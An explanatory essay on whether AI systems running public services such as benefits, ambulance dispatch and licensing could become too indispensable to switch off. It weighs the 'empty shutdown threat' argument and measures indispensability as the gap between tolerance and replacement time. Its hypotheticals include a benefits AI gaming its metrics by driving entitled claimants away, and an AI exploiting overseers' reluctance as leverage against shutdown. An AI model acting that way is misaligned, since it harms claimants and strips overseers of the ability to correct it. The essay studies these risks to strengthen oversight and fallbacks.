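# Indispensable AI-run public services as leverage against shutdown

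## What it would mean for AI to run essential services, and to be switched off

Public agencies pay pensions, send ambulances and issue licences. Computers have done much of the routine work for decades, and some governments now plan to let artificial intelligence (AI) make some of the decisions. An AI administration is a set of AI systems that do most of the work of public agencies, including making decisions that officials used to make. Its overseers are the elected or appointed people with legal authority to stop or replace it.

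One argument holds that overseers might never switch off AI systems that run essential services, even if they discovered that the systems were pursuing aims nobody in authority gave them. The overseers know that the pensioners, patients and shopkeepers who rely on the services would feel the effects first, so a threat to switch the systems off might be empty. How far this argument applies depends on what the services consist of, how much of the work the AI does, and which of several acts people mean by "switching it off".

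### The work inside three services

Government payments cover pensions, unemployment and disability benefits, tax refunds, public salaries and suppliers' invoices. To process a benefit claim, an agency checks who the applicant is, where they live and what they earn, applies the rules to those facts, calculates the amount and instructs a bank to pay it. It then handles changes of address and income, fraud checks, repayment demands and appeals. Ordinary software has long done the arithmetic and the transfer. AI could take over the work that needed a person: reading a messy set of documents, judging whether two people count as one household, choosing which claims to investigate, and deciding whether to stop payment during an investigation.

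In emergency response, a call-taker finds out where the caller is and what has happened, and ranks the urgency. A dispatcher sends a vehicle and often moves others to cover the gap. AI could do both jobs, while paramedics and firefighters would still do the physical work. If the AI stopped, the crews and ambulances would still be available, but nobody would be telling them where to go.

A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as driving, practising medicine or selling food. The licensing agency checks the applicant's evidence, sometimes inspects the premises, and grants or refuses the licence. It may attach conditions, and it also renews licences and occasionally suspends or revokes them. Much of this work is comparing documents with rules, which makes licensing an attractive place to start using AI, though a refusal can end someone's livelihood.

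Automating such steps creates an AI administration only if the AI does most of the work and that work includes making decisions. A program that raises pensions in line with inflation makes no decision that officials would consider theirs, and an agency could have AI draft nine in ten of its letters while staff still made every decision. A borderline case is an official who approves 400 AI recommendations an hour, or one every nine seconds. That official has probably stopped making decisions, even if they are still formally responsible for them.

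### Misaligned without breaking the law

An AI administration is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its legitimate overseers set or would accept. A system has an aim in this sense if its decisions steer steadily towards some result, whether or not it has an inner life. No minister can spell out every aim in advance, so a system is not misaligned if it sensibly fills a gap in its instructions with an aim its overseers would accept.

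Suppose a benefits agency wants its AI to decide claims quickly and accurately, so it measures the share of claims the AI closes on time and the share of its decisions that later prove wrong. Claims from people with irregular earnings are slow to decide and easy to get wrong. But if such a claimant gives up, the claim counts as closed and nobody finds an error in it. A system that optimises for the two measures may therefore come to ask these claimants for one document after another. Each request, taken alone, is within the agency's powers, because the law lets it ask for further evidence whenever a claim is unclear. If 10,000 of these claimants apply each month and the extra requests raise the share who give up from 5% to 20%, then 1,500 more people drop out each month, many of them entitled to the money, while both measures improve.

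The system in this example does well exactly what its designers tuned it to do, so it differs from a system with a fault such as a wrong formula, whose results the engineers themselves would call wrong. It also differs from a harsh policy, because nobody chose the result. A government that wanted fewer people with irregular earnings on benefits could legislate for that and answer for it at an election. The system in the example also does not resist being switched off. A misaligned administration might work to keep itself in place, but that is a further assumption that needs its own evidence.

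### How far governments had gone by late 2026

No state yet has an AI administration, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has announced a plan that would come close. In April 2026 its cabinet set out to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, which is software that carries out chains of tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government plans to roll out the systems in phases and will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt them.

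The deployments in the following months were smaller. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's executive committee, told officials in May that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was running around 140 AI assistants, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026). Middle East AI News counted four working agents in the first group that the government presented that month, and 50 federal bodies began 90-day sprints in June to build their own. The figures of 140 and four evidently refer to different things, and neither measures how many decisions the software makes without an official.

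By the end of November the cabinet had approved a full strategy and a common platform, FedAI, through which federal bodies will obtain AI models and exchange applications. Two days after the approval, the government named the first 17 partners, as Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap*. The strategy still consists of targets: AI training for 80,000 federal employees, a cut of at least 50% in the time that government operations take, and at least 90% of agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. The main target counts sectors, services and operations, so a ministry could presumably meet it with agents that only prepare files for an official to sign. The government's principle for the policy and strategy part of the programme, "human leads, AI enables", suggests a limited role of this kind, but the April announcement suggests a larger one.

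The government of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the emirates, is spending 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) on its digital services by 2027 and aims to become the first "AI-native" government. Its app, TAMM, offers more than 1,000 services. Since October 2025, a feature of the app called AutoGov has renewed licences, paid bills and booked routine health appointments (Rashid, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*). After consenting once, a resident no longer has to think about renewing a car registration.

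AutoGov suits easy licensing work, namely renewals in which little has changed and hardly anyone would expect a refusal. Residents can decline to use it. Renewing an identity card and paying a parking fine fall well short of running a government on AI, although *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the same app as proof that the emirate already does so. AI may take on harder work later. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports a partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that should cut processing times from days to minutes, and a plan to make AI agents part of the government's workforce.

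### Four acts that "switching off" can name

Switching off an AI that runs a public service can mean any of four acts: halting the computation, revoking the AI's legal authority, removing it from the service, or replacing it. Different people carry out these acts, and at very different speeds.

Halting the computation stops the model's output, and it can be very quick. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists among the company's safeguards a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, tracks the models at work across the company's research computers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The servers check whether a job still has permission to run each time it needs the model to generate more. A halt order marks the job as ended,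 and the servers refuse its next request. The delay comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it works again.

The 35-second figure applies to research jobs such as training and testing; OpenAI has separate procedures for taking down the models it offers to the public. More importantly, the figure covers only the time until the output stops, and leaves open who then does the work. That rarely matters in research, because an experiment can wait. If AI answered the calls in an emergency dispatch room, a halt order would silence the model within a minute, but the calls would keep coming at the same rate. Refusing every request by default also looks less attractive there, since a fault in the off switch would stop the dispatching of ambulances.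 The designers would have to weigh the risk of an AI that nobody can stop for a while against the risk of a service that stops by accident.

Who can switch a model off also depends on whose computers it runs on. A government that rents a model over the internet may have to ask the supplier to halt it, or cut its own connection. The UAE aims to keep at least 90% of its agentic systems on government infrastructure, which would presumably let officials halt those systems themselves.

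Revoking an AI's legal authority is a job for lawyers and ministers. The AI's output counts as an official decision only because a statute, or a delegation under one, gives it that effect. Once the overseers withdraw the delegation, any decision the AI issues has no legal force, even if the model is still running. Revocation may take only a signature, but it could take months if the legislature wrote the power into a statute. Halting the AI and revoking its authority can each happen without the other. A bank's computers will keep executing payment orders from a system that has lost its authority unless somebody also cancels its credentials. An agency that has halted its AI still owes every pension that falls due, because the duty to pay rests on the agency and not on the software.

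To remove the AI from a service, staff have to disconnect it from the records, accounts and programs it acted through. They must first find all those connections, including any inside contractors' products. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's AI model Claude from its systems in 2026 is an example.

Replacing the AI means having officials, simpler software or another company's model do the work to an acceptable standard. This is usually the slow part. New staff need training, access to the records, an account of where the AI left each unfinished case and why, and, for some posts, a formal appointment. There also have to be enough of them. Aletihad reports that Al Gergawi plans for 80,000 federal employees with AI to reach the productive capacity of 800,000. That is an aspiration and may prove inflated, but if it came true and the workload grew to match, halting the AI would leave the same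 80,000 people with ten times the work they could do unaided.

The workload may well grow, because the public has AI too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, collects 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which AI tools caused a surge in demand by making it easier to write to the government. Its three researchers think such surges are probably widespread already. They expect governments to be able to stop most of them, but the quickest remedies are fees and similar obstacles, which can also keep out people who need the service. An office that went back to human staff might therefore receive more applications than it did before it adopted AI, and need more staff than it had then. How long the public could wait in the meantime would depend on the service, since people can wait far longer for a fishing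 licence than for an ambulance.

### Shutdown and the slower alternatives

Shutdown means stopping the AI everywhere at once. Staged withdrawal means removing the AI on a schedule and bringing in a substitute at each step. Partial withdrawal leaves the AI in a function but reduces its authority, its access or its share of cases. Function-by-function withdrawal removes the AI completely from one service, such as licensing, while it keeps running others, such as payments.

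These courses put the four acts in different orders. In a shutdown, overseers halt the AI first, and the public waits for a replacement. In a staged withdrawal, they have a substitute ready before removing each part of the AI, so a system they no longer trust keeps working in the meantime. In the benefits example, a six-month schedule that left the AI its full powers until the last day would let another 9,000 claimants drop out. Partial withdrawal might do better in that case, because officials could within days take back the power to demand further evidence, while leaving the AI to calculate and pay benefits. But overseers can do this only if they have worked out which power is doing the damage, and the agency's own two measures would have shown only improvement.

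## The argument that shutdown threats would be empty, premise by premise

Overseers who can take one power away from an AI and leave it the rest have more choices than the argument about empty threats allows them. Written out, that argument has five premises:

1. An AI administration runs services that people cannot go without.
2. Stopping it would cause serious harm before any substitute worked.
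3. The overseers know this, and so does the AI.
4. Nobody believes a threat that would hurt the party making it more than giving way would.
5. The overseers can only stop everything or stop nothing.

If all five hold, the threat of shutdown fails and the AI is free of correction, whatever aims it pursues.

### Which premises are matters of fact

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and the first can be true even if the second is false. People cannot go without ambulance dispatch, but if a region kept enough trained dispatchers on call to take over within minutes, stopping the AI there would do little harm.

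Premise 3 is also empirical, though it concerns beliefs. An agency that has never practised working without its AI can only guess how long a replacement would take, and its guess could as easily be too high as too low. The AI would also need some idea of what its overseers would lose in a shutdown.

Premise 4 is the theoretical one, a claim about bargaining and deterrence that, if right, applies to trade unions and kidnappers as much as to ministers. Applying it requires estimating both the harm of a shutdown and the harm of leaving the misaligned AI in place. If leaving it in place would do more harm, the threat to shut it down is believable even though carrying it out would be terrible. An AI that wears some claimants down until they give up may therefore be safer from shutdown than one that drains the pension fund.

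Premise 5 is a factual claim about how engineers built the systems, what the law lets officials do, and how much those officials know. Writers seldom state it. They tend to imply it by referring to "the machines" or "the AI" as a single system with a single off switch.

### From a manifesto to "irreversible entanglement"

The fear of losing control to machines is older than computers. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, although its machines never take over. The narrower claim, that dependence alone would stop people from switching machines off, reached a wide readership in April 2000 through Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted a long passage from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy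 had read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning who wrote it. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of his, and he called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning.

Kaczynski begins with machines that do everything better than people can. In his scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make. The machines are then in effective control, though people didn't hand over power on purpose and the machines didn't seize it, and "turning them off would amount to suicide". This is the most extreme form of premise 2, since no human substitute would ever work. Kaczynski offers no evidence for it. Joy adds examples of technologies with unintended results, such as antibiotics, whose overuse bred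 resistant bacteria. These examples make the gradual shift of control more plausible, but none involves people who wanted to stop using something and found that they couldn't.

A quarter of a century later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the same drift in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security, and explain it by competition. They argue that firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose to firms that do, and that once AI sets the pace, keeping up takes more AI. People then lose the skills they would need to take charge again. They call the result "irreversible entanglement" and compare it to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But immense harm is not the same as irreversibility, and they estimate neither how great the harm would be nor how long it would last.

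In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to the state. They argue that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove that need. Their historical evidence is that rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

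This is in tension with the argument about empty threats, although people often treat the two as parts of one worry. A shutdown threat is empty only if overseers mind the public's suffering so much that they would rather tolerate a misaligned AI. A government that no longer needed its citizens might mind less. It could then credibly threaten to shut down the benefits system, but it would also have less reason to care whether the system treated claimants properly.

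### Reluctance without an adversary

None of these writers assumes that the AI intends to become hard to remove. Kulveit and colleagues say the process needs no deliberate scheme by AI systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of small, apparently sensible decisions by people. In both accounts the overseers would not stop the AI, which is a simpler situation than a contest of threats. The AI doesn't have to know its overseers' position, so neither the second half of premise 3 nor premise 4 is needed. The benefits system that wears claimants down would stay in place because nobody dared to remove it. To gain leverage in the full sense, meaning the ability to change what the overseers do because of what they would lose, an AI would have to notice their reluctance and use it. Whether AI systems do this is a separate question, with its own evidence.

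People can also be reluctant to shut down an AI for reasons other than harm to the public. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) analyse AI with a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. In one of their scenarios, the people in charge see that they ought to take an AI offline or restrict it, but don't because they depend on it. The dependence may be operational, as in premise 2. It may also be economic, political or psychological, as when powerful investors resist or decision-makers have put so much money and reputation into the project that they cannot admit it has gone wrong. A ready substitute would not remove the psychological dependence. The UAE is giving its ministers this kind of personal stake by assessing them partly on how fast they adopt agentic AI.

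Disagreement is another obstacle, and it is the main one in *Takeover Not Required*, Duncan Sabien's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants the world to agree to stop before AI becomes too powerful to control. Sabien recalls that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics protested that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country ended up with one minute of voluntary dimming. Sabien argues that a shutdown that killed people and cost billions would meet far stronger opposition, and that people would accept it only if they already shared a belief in the danger.

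The Edison story is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the essay concedes, people will accept less disruption for a tribute than for protection. Sabien is also discussing a harder problem, a worldwide response to a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), which would require rival powers to act together. The overseers of a single state's AI administration would still face angry pensioners, but they would not need the consent of a rival power such as China.

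All these works reason from analogy or hypothetical cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes loss-of-control scenarios in general as hypothetical and notes that expert opinion on their likelihood "varies greatly". No state has yet had an AI administration that could go wrong, so the lack of real cases is no reason to dismiss the argument. But the case for premises 1 and 2 has to come from particular services rather than the general literature.

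### Slow adoption and tested fallbacks

One reply is that institutions will have time to keep control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, may transform society, but only as fast as organisations can absorb it. In safety-critical work, they argue, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do because institutions and regulators set the speed. On this view, premise 1 becomes true slowly if at all, and existing institutions are enough to keep people in charge. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI policy, says Denmark can rely more on adapting its existing rules if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but may need entirely new institutions if they are wrong.

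This view concerns the speed of adoption, so better models alone do not refute it. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that readers who came round to their thesis after GPT-5 disappointed may have misunderstood it. The UAE's two-year plan for agentic AI is a fairer test. If the government meets its target with systems that make decisions, the prediction of "decades" will have been wrong for at least one state. The assistants and trial agents it had presented by mid-2026 are still compatible with the slower view. A rebuttal, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that impacts may arrive gradually only at first, and that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

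Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as an example of a normal technology, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the power grid as an example of something too essential to switch off. Both are right, because electricity spread over decades, under regulation, and rich countries still cannot do without it. Slow adoption gives a government time to keep trained staff and alternatives, but officials have to use that time, and the spare staff look more wasteful with each year that the AI works well. But governments regularly correct electricity companies with fines, orders and changes of management, and never need to threaten a national blackout.

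A more direct reply is to make premise 2 false. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that dependence can weaken control. An organisation may keep its legal authority over an AI and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They add that this is not inevitable, since independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested changeover procedures all make an interruption less disruptive. In their conceptual model, the ability to intervene depends on whether people can locate the harmful process, observe what it does, isolate it, and find someone with the authority to act. It also depends on how far important functions rely on the AI and how much independent fallback exists.

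The model has no numbers, but separating the last two factors is useful because two cities could rely equally on AI dispatch, and only the one without a practised human backup would be unable to switch it off safely. The backup also has to be independent of the fault. A second copy of the same AI would protect a city against a power cut in one data centre but not against misalignment, because the copy would have the same aims.

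Gruetzemacher connects this with overseers' willingness to act. The paper uses a definition from the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, under which regaining control is either "extremely costly or impossible", and counts overdependence, including a collective failure to agree on switching AI off, among the costly cases. Officials are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. If that is right, spending on fallbacks makes the threat of shutdown more believable as well as making a shutdown less harmful, but Gruetzemacher argues for this without testing it on officials.

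### Stopping everything or nothing

Suppose a state has no fallback, so the first four premises hold. The benefits agency pays a million people each month, and a substitute would take three months to build. A shutdown would cause three million missed payments. Leaving the AI running for those three months would drive away 4,500 more claimants, at the earlier example's rate of 1,500 a month. No minister would choose the shutdown, so nobody would believe the threat.

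But the minister could choose partial withdrawal and let staff decide when to demand further evidence. Claimants with irregular earnings would wait longer for a decision, which is probably better than driving them away, so the minister could credibly threaten this or simply do it. The first four premises therefore establish only that the threat of shutdown is empty, and the argument needs premise 5 to show that the AI is free of correction.

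Few writers defend premise 5, and several propose measures that contradict it. Gruetzemacher sorts responses to accidental loss of control into three classes of severity, from automatic kill switches and human checkpoints for particular systems to shutdowns across several countries. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI autonomy in specific domains, although they expect competition to weaken such limits. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines 15 developments that could deprive governments of the ability to restrain AI, and rates society's dependence on it as "difficult" to reverse, a grade below "almost impossible". The paper's plan would halt the training of more powerful models but let existing ones keep running, so the halt would harm the public less. But the plan assumes that existing models are not themselves catastrophically dangerous, so it helps less when the AI already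 running the services is the problem.

Sabien comes closest to defending premise 5. He imagines a hospital where deploying AI raises the number of lives saved each week from 100 to 200. Removing the AI would then amount to killing 100 patients a week, so each new system soon becomes "too crucial to abandon". The example considers only keeping the AI or removing it. A real hospital could let the AI go on reading scans while doctors took back the decision about who gets a bed, or it could switch to another company's model, and Sabien grants that AI is making it cheaper to switch software. His point about speed supports premise 5 better. If an AI is quickly gaining power, overseers may have no time to work out which parts to stop. They do have time when a benefits system loses claimants month after month, provided that they have noticed the losses.

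Even a power grid can be shut down in part. In the Texas outage of February 2021, the grid operator ordered cuts to some customers to save the rest of the network. Sabien puts the deaths in that outage at about 700, so a partial shutdown can be deadly too. Overseers may also be unwilling to order one. The reluctance that Barrett and colleagues describe applies to restricting an AI as well as taking it offline, and a minister who has promised voters decisions within minutes may be as unwilling to slow the system down as to stop it.

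## What makes a service indispensable

Whether a minister could accept shutting down an AI depends largely on how soon something else could do its work. This is a narrower question than whether the service is essential. People call a service indispensable for at least four reasons, and only one of them makes its provider hard to remove.

### Four properties that people confuse

A service is important if people would lose a great deal if it ended permanently. It is urgent if harm begins soon after it stops. State pensions are important, but the system that pays them could stop for a week between paydays and few pensioners would notice. A jammed exit barrier at a car park needs fixing within minutes, though little depends on it. Emergency call handling is both important and urgent.

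A service may also have only one provider. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency alone issues driving licences in Great Britain, and the telecoms company Telstra runs Triple Zero, the service behind Australia's emergency number, 000. Another provider may still be able to take over. In September 2026 an Australian Senate inquiry urged the government to consider running the emergency service itself, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. That advice makes sense only if someone other than Telstra could do the work, given time to prepare.

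Lastly, a service may have no substitute that could take over before serious harm begins. This alone makes the provider indispensable. A sole provider is dispensable if a replacement can arrive in time, and several providers are no help if customers cannot switch between them fast enough.

*SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, a set of rules from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, lists separate factors for financial firms to consider when working out which of their services matter most. These include whether clients could get the service elsewhere, how time-critical it is, how many clients use it and how important it is to the financial system.

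### Costs before and after adjusting

The political scientists Keohane and Nye (2012) draw a related distinction between a country's sensitivity and its vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence*, first published in 1977. Sensitivity is how much an outside change harms a country before it alters its policies, and vulnerability is how much the change still harms it afterward. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

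Import figures alone can therefore mislead. The United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but Keohane and Nye do not conclude that it was vulnerable to the exporters, because that would depend on what substitutes would cost "in time as well as money". The share of government work that AI does has the same limitation as a measure. If the UAE meets its target for agentic AI, that will suggest how sensitive the government is to losing the AI, but not how vulnerable it is.

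When a public service is shut down, whether people adjust soon enough can matter more than the cost after they adjust. One of the book's diagrams follows three countries after a shock such as a rise in oil prices. Country A suffers most at first, but its costs fall almost to nothing after it changes its policy. A country can usually get through a bad first year like that. Without an ambulance, someone in cardiac arrest will die within the hour, however good the later arrangements are.

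### The uncovered gap

Two lengths of time settle that. Tolerance time is how long the public can go without a service before serious harm begins. Replacement time is how long it takes to bring a substitute to an acceptable level of service. The difference between them is the uncovered gap:

uncovered gap = replacement time − tolerance time, or zero if the result is negative.

If people can go three days without a service and a substitute takes ten days, the gap is seven days. If they can wait two weeks, there is no gap, with four days to spare. Both periods start when the service stops, so any preparation beforehand shortens the replacement time.

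The gap leaves out lasting costs, which Keohane and Nye would count as vulnerability. Suppose human staff could take over a benefits office in time but would cost twice as much as the AI every year. Ministers might keep the AI to save money, but it would not be indispensable.

Tolerance time has an official counterpart in British banking and insurance, where the Prudential Regulation Authority makes each firm set an "impact tolerance" for every important service. This is the maximum tolerable disruption to the service, and it must include a length of time. To find it, a firm may imagine the service unavailable for a given period, judge the effect, and then try a longer period. The firm must assume the disruption will happen, however unlikely it is. The tolerance must also hold at peak times, so a benefits agency that followed this rule would set its tolerance for payday, when people are least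 able to wait.

An impact tolerance also depends on whose harm counts. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants the limit set at the point where further disruption would threaten the firm's soundness, an insurer's policyholders or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. The FCA asks firms to consider how many clients would suffer and how vulnerable they are. A firm regulated by both must identify two tolerances for some services, and they may differ. A large bank might survive a week-long outage, while customers without savings might be unable to buy food after two days. The overseers of an AI administration would also have to choose whose harm to count. The shorter tolerance seems right for them, because the argument about empty threats rests on harm to the public.

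Both regulators require firms to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, which amounts to requiring an uncovered gap of zero. But they also allow for cases in which continuing a service is worse than stopping it. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives the example of a firm that can no longer be sure its data are sound. A benefits AI that is wrongly driving claimants away is a similar case, because each day of service adds to the damage.

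### Three interruptions

On 18 September 2025 Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, botched a network upgrade and cut off many of its customers from the emergency service. The outage lasted almost 14 hours and covered South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage* reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed, citing an independent review by Kerry Schott that Optus commissioned. The outage was initially linked to four deaths, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*; RNZ reports two. In July 2026 the telecoms regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court, alleging that it had breached two legal duties on 1,005 occasions.

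Optus and its contractor Nokia took 13 of the 14 hours to understand the problem. Five people had told an Optus call centre that their emergency calls were not working, but it did not pass this on. Engineers thought the upgrade had caused the early alerts. Ordinary calls were still connecting by another route through the network, which probably made the fault harder to see.

Rival networks could take the emergency calls. A phone that cannot reach the emergency service through its own network should switch to any other in range. But the Optus review found that for many calls the switch may take 40 to 60 seconds, and people in an emergency are unlikely to hold on for that long (iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* quotes the passage). Many callers therefore had no substitute in time, even though there were several providers.

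The payment failure happened on 27 February 2025, when a hardware component broke at the European Central Bank (ECB). According to *On the treatment of settlement fails*, a statement from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, the fault hit T2S, which settles securities trades, from 08:07, and T2, which carries large payments between banks, from 10:15. Together the two systems settle more than 3 trillion euros a day, and for several hours neither could process anything. Reuters' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system* (2025), written that day, reported that ordinary bank customers had not felt the interruption. The Paypers' later *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* contradicts this, saying the outage lasted seven hours and delayed salaries and welfare payments for thousands of people.

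The ECB was better prepared than Optus. It had recently overhauled its crisis management after a string of outages in 2020, and it opened an emergency channel during the failure, according to TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). Some wages and benefits were still late, so the channel evidently did not carry every payment. The ECB also lost time because it suspected the database before it found the broken component, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025).

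T2 failed again early on 6 July 2026, and the ECB fixed it in under an hour (PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*). The system was just as important that morning, and the ECB still ran it, but banks had most of the working day left to settle payments.

Licensing fails more slowly. When Britain locked down in March 2020, the number of DVLA staff on site fell from about 3,300 to under 1,000, and only they could process paper applications. Until June the agency largely paused this work except for lorry and bus drivers. The backlog peaked in September 2021, when 1.1 million applications were unfinished, over five times the usual number, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of backlogs in driving licence applications* (2022). Strikes that summer had made the delays worse. The DVLA cleared the backlog of standard applications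 by July 2022, but in September it still had 207,000 applications from people with medical conditions, about twice the normal number. Over two and a half years, 3.3 million applications took longer than they should have.

The stoppage was partial. The DVLA handled nearly all online applications for ordinary licences within three working days. Many drivers whose paper renewals were stuck could legally keep driving while they waited, unless a doctor had advised against it. The government also lengthened the tolerance time by letting people put off renewing a photocard licence for up to 11 months, but this didn't help people who had no licence yet.

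BBC News' *Driving licence delays caused 'lost jobs and money'* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found some applicants had lost jobs or income and become isolated because of the delays. Epilepsy Action's *Inquiry into DVLA finds significant delays for driving licence applicants* (2023) says that three quarters of the 40 testimonies came from people with medical conditions. Because these 40 people chose to write in, their testimonies can't show how common such losses were, and the National Audit Office found no data on how many drivers stopped driving while they waited. The testimonies do show that tolerance time varies within one service. Waiting most of a year was tolerable for a retired driver renewing a photocard but not for someone who needed a medical decision to return to work.

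None of the three cases shows how long it would take to replace an AI. Restoring service after a deliberate shutdown would be quicker in one respect, because the overseers would know at once what had stopped and why, which took Optus 13 hours to work out. It would probably be much slower in another, because Optus and the ECB repaired their own systems and carried on, whereas overseers who no longer trusted the AI would need something else to do the work.

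The DVLA comes closer, because it had to build capacity. It rented and fitted out two offices and planned to recruit more than 400 extra staff, at an expected cost of £34 million over four years. In February 2020 it had modelled the effect of the pandemic and foreseen a backlog in paper applications, but not how long the disruption would last. An agency that estimated its replacement time without a rehearsal could easily misjudge the duration too. Capacity can be slow to build even without a lockdown. Learner drivers waited 22 weeks on average for a practical test in September 2025, and the agency in charge did not expect to cut the wait to seven weeks until November 2027, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025).

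### The gap with and without a fallback

The table applies the measure to services an AI might run. A standing fallback means staff, simpler software or another provider kept ready to take over, such as a staffed control room for ambulances or a program that repeats last month's benefit payments.

| Service | Tolerance time | Replacement time without fallback | Gap without fallback | Replacement time with fallback | Gap with fallback |
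|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch | 40 seconds | 60 days (assumed) | about 60 days | 10 seconds (assumed) | 0 |
| Benefit payments | 3 days (assumed) | 90 days (assumed) | 87 days | 2 days (assumed) | 0 |
| Licence renewals | 11 months | 10 months | 0 | 2 months (assumed) | 0 |
| First licences | 1 month (assumed) | 10 months | 9 months | 2 months (assumed) | 1 month |

The figures not marked as assumed come from the cases, though nobody measured them for this purpose. Forty seconds is the lower end of the delay that callers were unlikely to sit through, according to the Schott review. Eleven months is the extension British drivers received. Ten months is how long the DVLA took to bring standard applications down from their peak to the normal level. An agency that had lost its AI would probably take longer, since the DVLA's online service kept working throughout.

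Licence renewals have no gap even without a fallback, because the law can let people keep using an old licence. Overseers can therefore sometimes close a gap by lengthening the tolerance time, which may only require changing the rules. This would do little for benefits. If emergency bank loans doubled the tolerance time to six days, the gap would still be 84 days, whereas the fallback removes it. No rule change would help with ambulances.

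The length of a gap in service is a poor guide to the harm it does. Some people would lose jobs if no first licences were issued for nine months, but sixty days without emergency dispatch would be a catastrophe. At the rate of the Optus outage, about 43 calls an hour, some 62,000 calls would go unanswered, and that rate covers only one company's customers in part of Australia. The table also treats each service separately, but tolerance times may be shorter when several services fail together, as they did after a fire at a South Korean government data centre in 2025.

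### A vital service with a ready substitute

Rival networks were working throughout the Optus outage, but a delay of less than a minute in switching to them made Optus indispensable to many callers. If every phone had switched within five seconds, emergency calls would have been just as vital and urgent, but Optus would not have been indispensable for them, and most callers would hardly have noticed the fault.

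Overseers can also shut down an AI that dispatches ambulances if a staffed control room can take over within ten seconds. The control room then becomes indispensable until there is a second backup, but that doesn't prevent the overseers from stopping the AI.

A gap makes a provider indispensable only if the harm during it is serious, which depends on how many people run out of time before the substitute works. If the control room needed two minutes to take over, the formula would give a gap of 80 seconds and the AI would seem indispensable. But the changeover would happen only once, and at 43 calls an hour it would affect one or two callers. The overseers could also schedule it for a quiet time of night. In the Optus outage, the delay affected every call over almost 14 hours.

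A substitute also needs enough capacity. A control room that could answer only 20 calls an hour would replace less than half of the service, and the remaining calls would go unanswered. The Prudential Regulation Authority lets firms combine a time limit with a minimum share of normal capacity, and a government could define an acceptable substitute in the same way.

A faulty provider can also block a substitute that is ready, and in that case switching the provider off completely is safer than leaving it half working. If a mobile tower keeps transmitting after it has lost its link to the emergency service, phones may stay connected to it instead of looking for another network. The Australian Government's *Bean review nationwide Optus outage* explains the remedy, called "wilting", in connection with an earlier failure in 2023. The company powers down the faulty towers so that another network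 can carry the calls.

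## Whether being indispensable gives power

For almost 14 hours, Optus was indispensable to many people trying to call an ambulance, but this gave it no leverage over them or over the regulator that later took it to court. People have long asked whether being indispensable is enough to give officials and workers leverage, and strikers have tested this most directly.

### Officials, slaves and occupying armies

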